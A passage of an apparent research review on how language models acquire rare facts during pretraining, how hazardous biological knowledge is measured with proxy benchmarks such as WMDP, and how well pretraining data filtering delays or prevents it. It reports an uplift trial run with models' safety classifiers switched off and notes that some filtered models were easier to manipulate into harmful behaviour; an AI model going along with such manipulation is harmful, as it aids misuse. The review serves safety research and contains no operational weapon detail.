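| Comparing the size of two countries | OLMo 2 32B | 400 billion | 150 to 1,500 |
| Comparing the size of two countries | OLMo 2 13B | 1 trillion | 60 to 600 |
| Simplest two-hop reasoning | Models with 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 60 to 600 |

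By this estimate, a model learns a fact that appears in 30 documents after it learns every ability in the table. This supports the claim reasonably well for facts this rare and reasoning this simple. Forgetting would strengthen the support, because the model would need more exposures to learn the fact.

The ranges are very rough. The number of exposures comes from a very small model, and larger models may need fewer. The dates come from models trained on different text and tested in different ways.

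### The case against

The argument from opportunity fails for harder reasoning, because ordinary text requires it less often and it depends on other skills. If reasoning means scoring 50 on the composite mathematics tests mentioned earlier, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached it only during annealing, after nearly 6 trillion tokens. By then, a fact that appears in only 100 documents would have had its 100 exposures. By this definition, most facts that people would call obscure are learned before reasoning.

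Many facts also fall within the ranges in the table, where either the fact or the reasoning could come first. A model might learn the footbridge fact from the earlier examples, which appears in 500 documents, before or after it can compare two countries, depending on the model and how many exposures it needs.

A model may never learn a fact that appears in four documents, in which case it is misleading to call the fact late. The claim that rare facts arrive after reasoning applies best to facts that are common enough for the model to learn by the end of training but rare enough to take trillions of tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how many facts fall in this range. The early learning that Nadkarni and colleagues found can't establish that number, because their tests covered only the start of training.

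The disagreement therefore stems from differences in how rare the facts are and how hard the reasoning is. The claim that rare facts arrive after general reasoning is probably true when the facts appear in a few dozen documents and the reasoning is the simple kind that models learn in their first few hundred billion tokens, but it is probably false as a general law.

### How a pass mark can reverse the order

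Even with one set of facts and one kind of reasoning, the order can depend on the score that counts as having learned something. These invented scores come from a single model:

| Tokens | Rare facts recalled | Reasoning questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 24% | 10% |
| 2 trillion | 33% | 30% |
| 3 trillion | 38% | 55% |
| 4 trillion | 42% | 70% |
| 5 trillion | 45% | 75% |

The order in which the model learns rare facts and reasoning depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 20%, it learns rare facts by 1 trillion tokens and reasoning by 2 trillion. At 40%, it learns reasoning by 3 trillion tokens and rare facts by 4 trillion. At 50%, it never learns rare facts.

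Setting the mark as a share of the final score doesn't solve the problem. With the mark at half, rare facts again come first, at 1 trillion tokens compared with 3 trillion. A relative mark also counts a weak skill as learned once the model nears its own low ceiling, as happened with RoBERTa. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, the order in which skills were learned varied much more between models under relative marks than under fixed ones. Fixed marks are probably better for measuring when a model can do something useful, but the result still depends on which mark is chosen, and just as much on how difficult the questions are.

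Some findings depend more than others on the threshold for counting a fact as learned. Elhelo and colleagues counted a fact as learned when the model's average probability for the right answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6, and repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the share of cases in which a known fact failed to appear in another question format stayed between 48% and 51%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 50.3% at the 0.6 threshold to 33.5% at 0.8, where there were also fewer cases to test.

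The question format can also make a model appear to learn facts and reasoning in a different order than it did. Before a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions, it may score at chance on facts it can already produce by completing a sentence. Once it learns the format, its scores on facts and reasoning can jump together, even though its knowledge and reasoning ability haven't changed much.

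### The missing comparison

A direct comparison would plot recall of rare facts and reasoning test scores for the same checkpoints, with the facts sorted by how many documents state them. No one seems to have published such a plot for an open model in 2025 or 2026, although the necessary checkpoints and training text are public for several models.

Su and colleagues come fairly close to testing this. Using checkpoints of six open models, they compared variable questions, whose likelihood depended on the year of the web text, with stable ones. After adjustment for difficulty, final scores on the variable questions were 6.9 points higher in science and general knowledge tests, but only 0.5 points higher in common-sense tests. This suggests that the late gains are mostly in knowledge. But scores on the variable questions did not rise significantly faster in the second half of training once the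 researchers averaged the results within each of the four model families. They also used only multiple-choice questions and did not count documents.

A better test would measure recall of rare facts with open-ended questions, and reasoning with questions that supply all the necessary facts, so that missing knowledge couldn't lower the reasoning score. Researchers would also lower the learning rate before testing each checkpoint, as the Olmo 3 team did.

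Researchers could report how much of the final model's rare knowledge it already has when its reasoning reaches a given level, rather than the point in training when each ability appears. In the invented example, the model answers 55% of the reasoning questions after 3 trillion tokens. It recalls 38% of the rare facts at that point and 45% at the end, so it already has about 84% of its final score on rare facts. With a pass mark of 40%, it would have seemed not to have learned the rare facts yet.

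## How hazardous knowledge is measured and how rare it is in training text

Researchers can publish the questions they use to measure how well a model recalls facts about obscure footbridges. They can't do the same for weapons, because a good enough set of questions and answers would help someone make a weapon. Public research therefore uses proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. A proxy for knowing how to forge banknotes, for example, could include questions about paper, inks and printing presses. AI companies and governments have more sensitive tests, but they keep many of them private, so outsiders can't run them on the checkpoints of an open model.

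### What WMDP tests

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a proxy that many later studies use. Its name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and it consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The released version has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing hazardous knowledge in models, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (One version of the original paper describes a larger set of 4,157.)

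Specialists in each field first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about knowledge that would help the attacker. They looked for knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The team dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. The set cost more than $200,000 to make.

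Li and colleagues warn that a high WMDP score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real project. They consider a low score more informative, since a model that lacks the tested knowledge probably can't help much. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. The test can't show whether a model would give a useful explanation when asked.

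The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous ones. Two models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team applied a method for suppressing the knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that the proxy works, though the team tested only two models and produced both sets of questions through the same process.

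The check is weaker evidence about when models learn these facts. Many of the public biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably trained on. If the withheld facts appear in fewer documents, a model could learn them later and still score similarly on both sets by the end of training. Testing a series of checkpoints on the withheld questions would show whether this happens, but only people with access to those questions could do it.

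The cybersecurity part is a poor measure of when a model learns facts, because much of it doesn't test recall. In the larger version of the set, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret computer code or network data, so a rising score could mean that the model has become better at reasoning about code. Some questions also don't test dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) put the number at 20 of 128 sampled questions. It estimated that a model scoring 58% would still score about 30% if it lost all its dangerous knowledge and kept the rest.

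The biology part is more relevant to rare facts, but strong models now do well on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% in the original paper. Four open models, two of them designed for programming, scored between 78.1% and 86.4% in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Researchers can still use the test to track a model as it learns, but it is less useful for comparing strong models.

### Why different versions give different dates

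A model can answer many of the biology questions without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while choosing at random would score 25%. Three existing models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given the four answers without the question.

The team made two versions that are harder to guess:

- The guess-resistant subset leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question. This leaves 868.
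- The completion version doesn't show the model the options. Researchers take the answer with the highest log probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that don't work without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. This leaves 1,076.

The same models get very different scores on the three versions:

| Model | Full biology test | Guess-resistant subset | Completion version |
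|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, trained on unfiltered text | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma 3 beats the team's own model by 8 to 9 points on both multiple-choice versions, but the two are level on the completion version. So the choice of version can change whether one model seems to know more than the other.

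A simple correction for guessing makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and chooses evenly among the four options for the rest. Then:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, so *k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

For OLMo 2 7B, this gives 56% on the full test, 44% on the guess-resistant subset and 24% on the completion version. The correction works badly on the full test, where always choosing the longest answer, which requires no biology, would count as knowing 28% of the answers.

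To see what this does to learning times, suppose a model ends its training with roughly OLMo 2's scores. The earlier rows here are invented:

| Tokens | Full biology test | Guess-resistant subset | Completion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 46% | 30% | 26% |
| 2 trillion | 52% | 41% | 29% |
| 3 trillion | 58% | 48% | 34% |
| 4 trillion | 63% | 53% | 38% |
| 5 trillion | 67% | 58% | 43% |

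If a score of 50% counts as having the knowledge, the model has it by 2 trillion tokens on the full test and by 4 trillion on the guess-resistant subset, but never on the completion version. If the pass mark is 40%, the model reaches it by 1, 2 and 5 trillion tokens, respectively. At 1 trillion tokens, the model may have learned little more than to prefer long answers.

The guess-resistant subset may leave out some real knowledge along with the guesses. A model might pick the right answer without seeing the question because it knows enough biology to recognize the only true statement among the four. There is some evidence for this, because filtering biology text out of training lowered scores on the 405 excluded questions by 24 points, compared with 9 on the other 868. The remaining questions are probably harder, which would make models seem to learn the knowledge later than they do.

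A model's score also depends on how familiar it is with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues further trained their finished unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, and its score on the guess-resistant subset rose by only 2 points. But the model had already trained on a large amount of question-and-answer text in its annealing phase, so a checkpoint from before that phase could gain more.

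Small score changes between checkpoints are also unreliable. With 868 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction, and with the 408 chemistry questions it is nearly 5. If a model improves by half a point per checkpoint, the scores can show only roughly when it reached a given level.

### Whether hazardous knowledge is rare

"Hazardous knowledge" covers things that appear in training text with very different frequencies. The same is true of a harmless subject like cheesemaking. Millions of documents mention that bacteria turn milk sour, but the effect of one unusual strain on one kind of cheese may be in three papers and a review. Cheesemakers learn mostly by practice how the curd should feel when it is ready to cut, so few of them write it down.

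The background science of hazardous fields is common in training text. Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias cover it because doctors, engineers and students need it. If a model needs 10 to 100 exposures to learn a fact, as estimated earlier, it learns most of this science early in a long training run.

Specialized findings are the facts a model is most likely to learn late or not at all, like those about the village church and the floor varnish in the earlier examples. But papers cite and summarize each other, so a result that specialists consider obscure can still appear in dozens of documents.

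Document frequency hardly applies to practical skill, such as knowing why an experiment keeps failing or what a healthy sample looks like, because that skill isn't a single statement that could appear 30 times in the training text. A model might piece some of it together from troubleshooting guides and forum posts, or work it out by reasoning, but text alone may never supply the rest.

WMDP covers these kinds of knowledge unevenly. It includes some questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but Li and colleagues say parts of the biology set mainly cover knowledge an unskilled person could easily find online. In the larger version of WMDP, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions are about general knowledge. A model's score could therefore rise substantially before it learns anything rare.

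A real project would need many pieces of knowledge, so the rarest necessary piece may matter more than the average. If a task needs 20 facts and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each right, it has only about a 12% chance of getting them all right. An average score of 90% would not show this. But a person using the model could look up some of the missing facts, so a single gap may not be much of an obstacle.

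### Counting related documents

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best public figures for how much pretraining text is related to hazardous biology. They had a language model extract scientific terms from papers related to the WMDP biology questions, and kept 6,178 of the terms. They then built a deliberately broad filter that flags any document containing at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents in the pretraining text, or roughly 35 million.

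This is a loose upper bound on the amount of related English text. The filter caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, so it probably missed few, though most of the test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. It also caught a lot of ordinary medical and biological text, because its list contains terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A news report about a vaccine could easily contain two of the terms without including anything hazardous.

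The team's own labels suggest a much lower number. A language model reviewed about 75,000 of the flagged web documents and labeled about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. If those documents are typical, about 1% of the pretraining documents, or some 4 million, are relevant. That is still far more than the 24,453 in Li and colleagues' collection of closely related papers.

None of these figures is a count of hazardous facts. A relevant document may state many specialized findings or none. 4 million documents could repeat the same few thousand facts, which would then be common, or each contribute a different fact, in which case almost all of them would be rare. To find out, researchers would have to count the documents that state each fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions. No such count seems to be public, perhaps partly because a list of hazardous facts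 sorted by how easy they are to find would be dangerous to publish.

The large amount of related text could still make specialized biological findings easier to recall, as additional biographies did for rare people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

The mix of text also matters. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their unfiltered model to do reasonably well on WMDP, so they included a high proportion of scientific text in its annealing phase. Academic papers made up 23% of that phase. Such a mix makes specialized findings much more frequent near the end of the run, so a model may learn some that it would otherwise have missed.

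### Tracing answers to individual tokens

Researchers can also estimate which parts of the text make a model better at answering, rather than counting documents. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for WMDP's biology questions in *Bergson*. They took one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and trained it further on 130 million tokens, most of them from papers related to the test. They then worked backwards through every step of this extra training to calculate how much each token had raised or lowered performance on the guess-resistant subset.

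To check the result, the researchers repeated the extra training without the 10% of tokens that had helped most. This raised the model's loss on the test questions by 0.062, while leaving out a random 10% raised it by only 0.003. So even in text chosen for its relevance, the model learns disproportionately from a small share of the tokens. Counting whole documents therefore overstates how much useful text there is.

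However, a loss increase of 0.062 is small. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the right answer fell by about 6%. Evidently, either the model learned much of the same material from the rest of the text, or the most helpful tokens were partly about how to answer such questions.

Quirke and colleagues traced tokens from the extra training, not from pretraining, so their results can't show when a model would have learned these facts in an ordinary run. Extending the method to trillions of tokens would take a huge amount of computation, and methods that need less are far less accurate. In a test on a small model, the exact method's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results of retraining the model without some of the text, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for three methods that need less computation.

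### Missing scores from the middle of training

No published study seems to follow individual hazardous facts through pretraining and record when a model learns them. Published curves of WMDP scores across an open model's pretraining checkpoints also seem to be missing, although producing them would take fairly little compute.

The closest estimate of when a model learns this material comes from how O'Brien and colleagues set their training budget. They trained their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model only until it passed 50% on the full biology test, which took 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion of annealing. But always choosing the longest answer scores within 4 points of that mark, and the model's scores on the two harder versions of the test indicate that it had not yet learned most of the material.

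The team released intermediate checkpoints for most of its models, so other researchers could plot scores on all three versions of the test over the course of training. Comparing the curves would show how much the test format affects when a model appears to learn something. Grouping the questions by document frequency would also separate textbook biology from findings that appear in only a handful of papers.

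### Knowledge and the ability to use it

Knowing exactly when a model learned hazardous facts would not tell us when it became dangerous. The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on basic tasks, such as growing cells, that together simulate a process used in virology.

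Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did help somewhat with parts of the work. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference could be due to chance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done as well as read about it.

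Hong and colleagues chose these models because they did well on biology benchmarks, so the result is good evidence that high scores don't translate directly into practical help for beginners. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and experts might benefit more or less than beginners.

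Li and colleagues had anticipated the objection that a lack of equipment and materials holds people back more than a lack of knowledge. They answer that these obstacles may shrink as laboratories automate their work or do it for outside customers. If so, knowledge that was of little use to beginners in 2025 could become more useful later, even if the model stays the same.

AI companies now base their decisions on what a model can help people do. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) applies two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a lower one for help with making existing weapons and a higher one for help with making new kinds. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower threshold, and released it with additional biological safeguards. The model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the higher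 threshold. According to Anthropic, these limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

That judgment doesn't depend on whether the model can recall particular facts. A model could know nearly every published finding in a field and remain below the higher threshold because it plans experiments badly. It could also cross the threshold by reasoning better, without learning any new facts. Such judgments are slow to make. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes how much the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. A developer can't repeat those evaluations at dozens of checkpoints, but it can easily repeat a multiple-choice test.

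## What happens when hazardous documents are removed before training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning hazardous facts by removing, before training, the documents that teach them. No filter finds every such document, so the model still trains on the ones the filter misses. Whether it then learns a fact late or not at all depends largely on how often the remaining documents containing that fact appear during training.

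### Delay or prevention

Suppose a fact comes up once every 10 billion tokens, slightly more often than the footbridge fact from the earlier examples. If a filter catches 95% of the documents that state it, one in twenty remains, and the average gap between exposures grows twentyfold, to 200 billion tokens. In general:

new gap = old gap ÷ (1 − share of documents caught)

Under the count rule, the model takes twenty times as long to learn the fact. It never learns it under a rate rule with a threshold near 100 billion tokens, because each gain fades before the next exposure. The table below is only an illustration, which assumes that the fact needs 30 exposures and uses the rough guess of the threshold for one model discussed earlier.

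| Share of documents caught | Average gap in tokens | Tokens for 30 exposures | Can gains build up with a threshold of 100 billion tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 billion | 300 billion | Yes |
| 50% | 20 billion | 600 billion | Yes |
| 80% | 50 billion | 1.5 trillion | Yes |
| 95% | 200 billion | 6 trillion | No |
| 99% | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | No |

In a training run of fixed length, a long enough delay prevents the model from learning a fact at all. With 95% of the documents removed, 30 exposures take 6 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A model trained for only that run's length would probably lack the fact under either rule. The rules lead to different predictions only if training continues for much longer on the same mix of text. If the count rule is right, a filter that is strong enough for one run may be too weak for a longer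 one.

The same filter affects common and rare facts very differently. If it caught 95% of the 60,000 documents that give the symbol for tungsten, 3,000 would remain, and the model would have its 30 exposures after about 60 billion tokens instead of 3 billion, which is still very early in the run. The varnish fact, with four documents, appeared too rarely to be learned even without the filter. The filter matters most for facts in between, such as the footbridge fact, which would go from 500 documents to 25, fewer than the 30 it needs.

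This arithmetic assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. They probably aren't, so the average catch rate is a poor guide to how many documents about a particular fact remain. A keyword filter might catch every paper that uses a substance's technical name and miss every forum post that uses its nickname. If two facts start out in the same number of documents, the filter could then remove all the documents for one and none for the other.

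Related documents can make a document easier to learn from, as the extra biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A filter that removes most of a field also removes these related documents, so it could be more effective than the table suggests. But a model might work out some missing facts from text that the filter had no reason to remove.

### Training the same model with and without the documents

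O'Brien and colleagues provide the best public test of filtering for hazardous knowledge. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of English web text, followed by an annealing phase of 50 billion tokens. One model trained on the unfiltered text. The others trained on filtered versions, with some text repeated a second time to match the original length. Training was otherwise identical, so differences in scores should come from the filtering, apart from chance variation.

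The filters had up to two stages. The first was the keyword search described earlier. In some versions, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The classifier was a small language model that had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents. The three most informative versions were these:

- The strong filter removed everything the keyword search flagged, which was about one document in twelve in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% of documents in the annealing phase.
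- The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier during annealing, where it removed only 5.0% of documents. The team replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.
- The extra-weak filter used the classifier throughout, with a much higher bar for removing a document. It removed 0.9% of documents in the main stage and 2.0% in annealing.

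Filtering with both stages throughout added only 0.83% to the compute for one training run, and using the classifier only in annealing added 0.61%. About half of the larger figure came from generating practice documents for the classifier, which wouldn't take more compute for a larger model.

EleutherAI is a non-profit research group whose members worked on the study. Its page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model trained on unfiltered text, lists the scores of the whole series. The first two columns give scores on the harder versions of WMDP's biology test, where guessing would score about 25%. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and text comprehension.

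| Filter | Guess-resistant subset | Completion version | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Extra-weak | 38% | 29% | 44% | 56% |
| Weak | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Strong | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |

The model trained on strongly filtered data scored at chance on the completion version. On the guess-resistant subset, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because a model can still rule out some wrong answers from their wording or from general knowledge of biology.

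The general scores barely changed. The weak filter's lead on the general average is probably not a real benefit, because it comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and scores on that test swung widely during annealing. The MMLU score fell by nearly 2 points under the strong filter. Some of that drop may be intended, because four of MMLU's 57 subjects cover biology, virology and genetics.

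Most surprisingly, the extra-weak filter removed fewer than 1% of documents from the main stage but eliminated about 60% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the completion version of the test. The knowledge this test measures therefore seems to depend on a small share of the training text, as Quirke and colleagues' tracing of individual tokens also suggested.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding documents with false information about the subject. These didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the WMDP biology test. Since false documents can't have taught the models the right answers, the team suspects that they made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess. A rise of a few points on WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a filtered model has started to learn the facts.

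### What the end points reveal about timing

These scores show that filtering left the models with less knowledge after 550 billion tokens, but they don't show whether it permanently prevented the models from learning the material or only delayed it. The team trained all the models only that long, which was enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50% on the full biology test.

EleutherAI also lists scores from the end of the main stage, which gives two points on each curve:

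| Filter | Guess-resistant subset, 500 billion tokens | Guess-resistant subset, 550 billion | Completion version, 500 billion | Completion version, 550 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 43% | 36% | 36% |
| Strong | 33% | 35% | 26% | 24% |

Annealing did not raise the unfiltered model's score on the completion version, even though nearly a quarter of the annealing text was academic papers. The model's score on the guess-resistant subset rose by 5 points during annealing. Some of that rise probably came from practice with questions, since the strongly filtered model gained 2 points without the relevant papers. The remaining 3 points are within the margin of error. So there is no clear sign that annealing taught the unfiltered model much hazardous-proxy knowledge, though a longer annealing phase might have.

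Researchers could plot the missing curve and use it to find the point at which the unfiltered model passed each filtered model's final score, because EleutherAI released 101 checkpoints from the main stage of each pretraining run, about one every 5 billion tokens, and another 11 from each annealing phase. For example, if the unfiltered model had reached 29% on the completion version after 200 billion tokens, the extra-weak filter would have slowed learning by a factor of 550 ÷ 200, or 2.75.

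This method can't measure how much the strong filter delays learning. A model at chance on the completion version scores the same as an untrained model, so the result is consistent with a tenfold delay, a thousandfold delay or complete prevention. Weaker filters are more useful for studying timing because they leave some measurable knowledge.

The length of the training run also limits what the result implies for larger projects. The keyword search caught about 98% of relevant documents in the team's own test. If it caught the same share for every fact in the real training text, exposures to each fact would have been fifty times further apart. Under the count rule, a filtered model would then need about 27 trillion tokens of similar new text to get as many exposures as the unfiltered model got in 550 billion. Some developers already train on more than 20 trillion tokens. Under a rate rule,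 the model might not learn the facts even from that much text. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Delay measured by how well a model predicts text

Another way to measure delay is to compare how well models predict text from the filtered domain. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result as a share of the unfiltered model's training compute. A score of 0.5 means the filtered model predicts the text as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training.

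They first tested removal on children's stories sorted by topic. A small model trained on no stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on such stories. It had learned most of what it needed to predict them from other stories, including grammar, common words and how stories tend to go. By this measure, removing every labelled document on a subject delayed learning by a factor of only about 1.5.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and papers, with 1% extra text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. In one test, they labelled only half of the data, so the filter missed about half of the text in each filtered domain. The count rule predicts a score of 0.5, because the filtered model got half as many exposures, but the actual score was 0.85. Much of the improvement in predicting technical papers evidently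 comes from things other than the facts in them, so the delay for a particular fact could be much longer than one would estimate from the average loss. The group also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the documents that a filter misses can matter. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter caught every Spanish story, the model predicted Spanish very poorly. Its predictions improved quickly when the researchers let even a small percentage through.

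A model can learn a language more easily than a rare technical fact from the documents that a filter misses. Every Spanish story contains the same common words and grammar, so even 1% of the stories gives a model thousands of exposures to them, while a rare fact may appear in none of the missed documents. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both widely repeated material, such as a field's vocabulary and general methods, which a model can still learn after imperfect filtering, and individual findings, which it often can't.

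The same team trained a larger model, with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. They plotted the loss on biology against the loss on other subjects at checkpoints throughout training. These are among the few published curves that compare filtered and unfiltered models during training, but they track average loss rather than individual facts. The model predicted biology less well when the team also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so it had been learning some biology from those articles.

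### How quickly filtered models relearn

How quickly a model picks up the filtered facts in further training is evidence of whether filtering kept it from learning them or only hid knowledge it had already stored. A little training should bring back stored knowledge, but a model that never learned the facts should have to learn them more or less from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues continued training their filtered models on text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still scored noticeably below the original unfiltered model. Models that had learned the knowledge and then had it suppressed regained it after far less training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

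The filtered models may still have been behind after further training because they hadn't seen enough relevant text, not because they couldn't learn the subject. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 1% of the unfiltered model's pretraining documents were relevant, or some 5 billion tokens. The further training supplied only about 6% as much text, though that text was more closely related to the test.

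The Wikipedia experiment fits this reading. The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology text during pretraining. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to predict biology equally well, roughly two thirds of what they had missed.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model, which had trained on around 20 billion tokens in all.

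The difference probably lies in what each experiment measured. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages but tested them on predicting medical papers. Even the unfiltered model may have been unfamiliar with the style of those papers, so the filtered model could catch up by learning the style. It can't have learned much medicine from so little text. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to factual questions, and Shilov and colleagues used the same kind of text for pretraining and testing. Anyone describing how fast a filtered model relearns therefore has to specify whether they mean predicting text or recalling facts.

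Filtering is also clearly limited in models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at predicting them, but the effect did not last under further training.

Their results also show that filtering can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned. In the largest model, more than three quarters of the loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering tended to have less effect on families that the unfiltered models predicted poorly. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions had a similar result for rare facts.

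### Using supplied text without stored facts

A filtered model may still be able to use hazardous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers related to WMDP's biology questions and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked every model the questions twice, once without the abstract and once with it.

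The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and much better with them. O'Brien and colleagues describe their performance with the abstracts as near the unfiltered model's, though slightly lower. The filtered models had evidently learned to read and use scientific text from the documents that the filter left in. A model can therefore reason about a subject without having stored the facts, so its reasoning ability is weak evidence of which rare facts it knows.

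The test requires little reasoning. The team asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, and each abstract contained the answer. Real work in a field involves finding the right papers, noticing when they conflict and filling in what they leave out. Background knowledge helps with all of this, and the filtered models' slightly lower scores may mean that they lacked some of it. The gap could be wider on harder questions.

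Filtering does little to stop a model from using hazardous information that it can look up, and many current models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could often find the same information by searching directly, in which case the model adds less. Filtering should therefore be most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or that the model would have to combine from many obscure sources.

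The ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could let only approved biologists connect it to a specialized library. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the company couldn't control what people supply to it.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar but smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or mathematics. Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the knowledge the test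 could detect, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with.

Chen and colleagues also show that it is hard to judge a filter before training with it. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents on examples written by a language model. The most accurate method took too much compute to run on all the training text, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a method that needed less. In actual training, this two-step filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, and the first method worked better alone. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the model-written examples.

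This is a problem for calculating the delay, which requires knowing the share of relevant documents that a filter catches in real training text. The 98% figure for O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search has the same weakness, since it rests mostly on scientific papers. A filter could do very well on papers and still miss lecture notes, forum posts or text in other languages.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which models trained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained with it. They suggest that a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge, whereas it learns a scientific fact from a small number of documents. This explanation is still speculative, but it fits the evidence that learning a rare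 fact depends heavily on the few documents that state it.

Their own experiment covers one field, one model size and one language, and it tests harmless proxies with multiple-choice questions. Filtering may be harder in cybersecurity, because a model could learn much of the relevant skill from ordinary programming text. Filters can also be more precise than theirs. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens instead of whole documents.

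### What developers have disclosed

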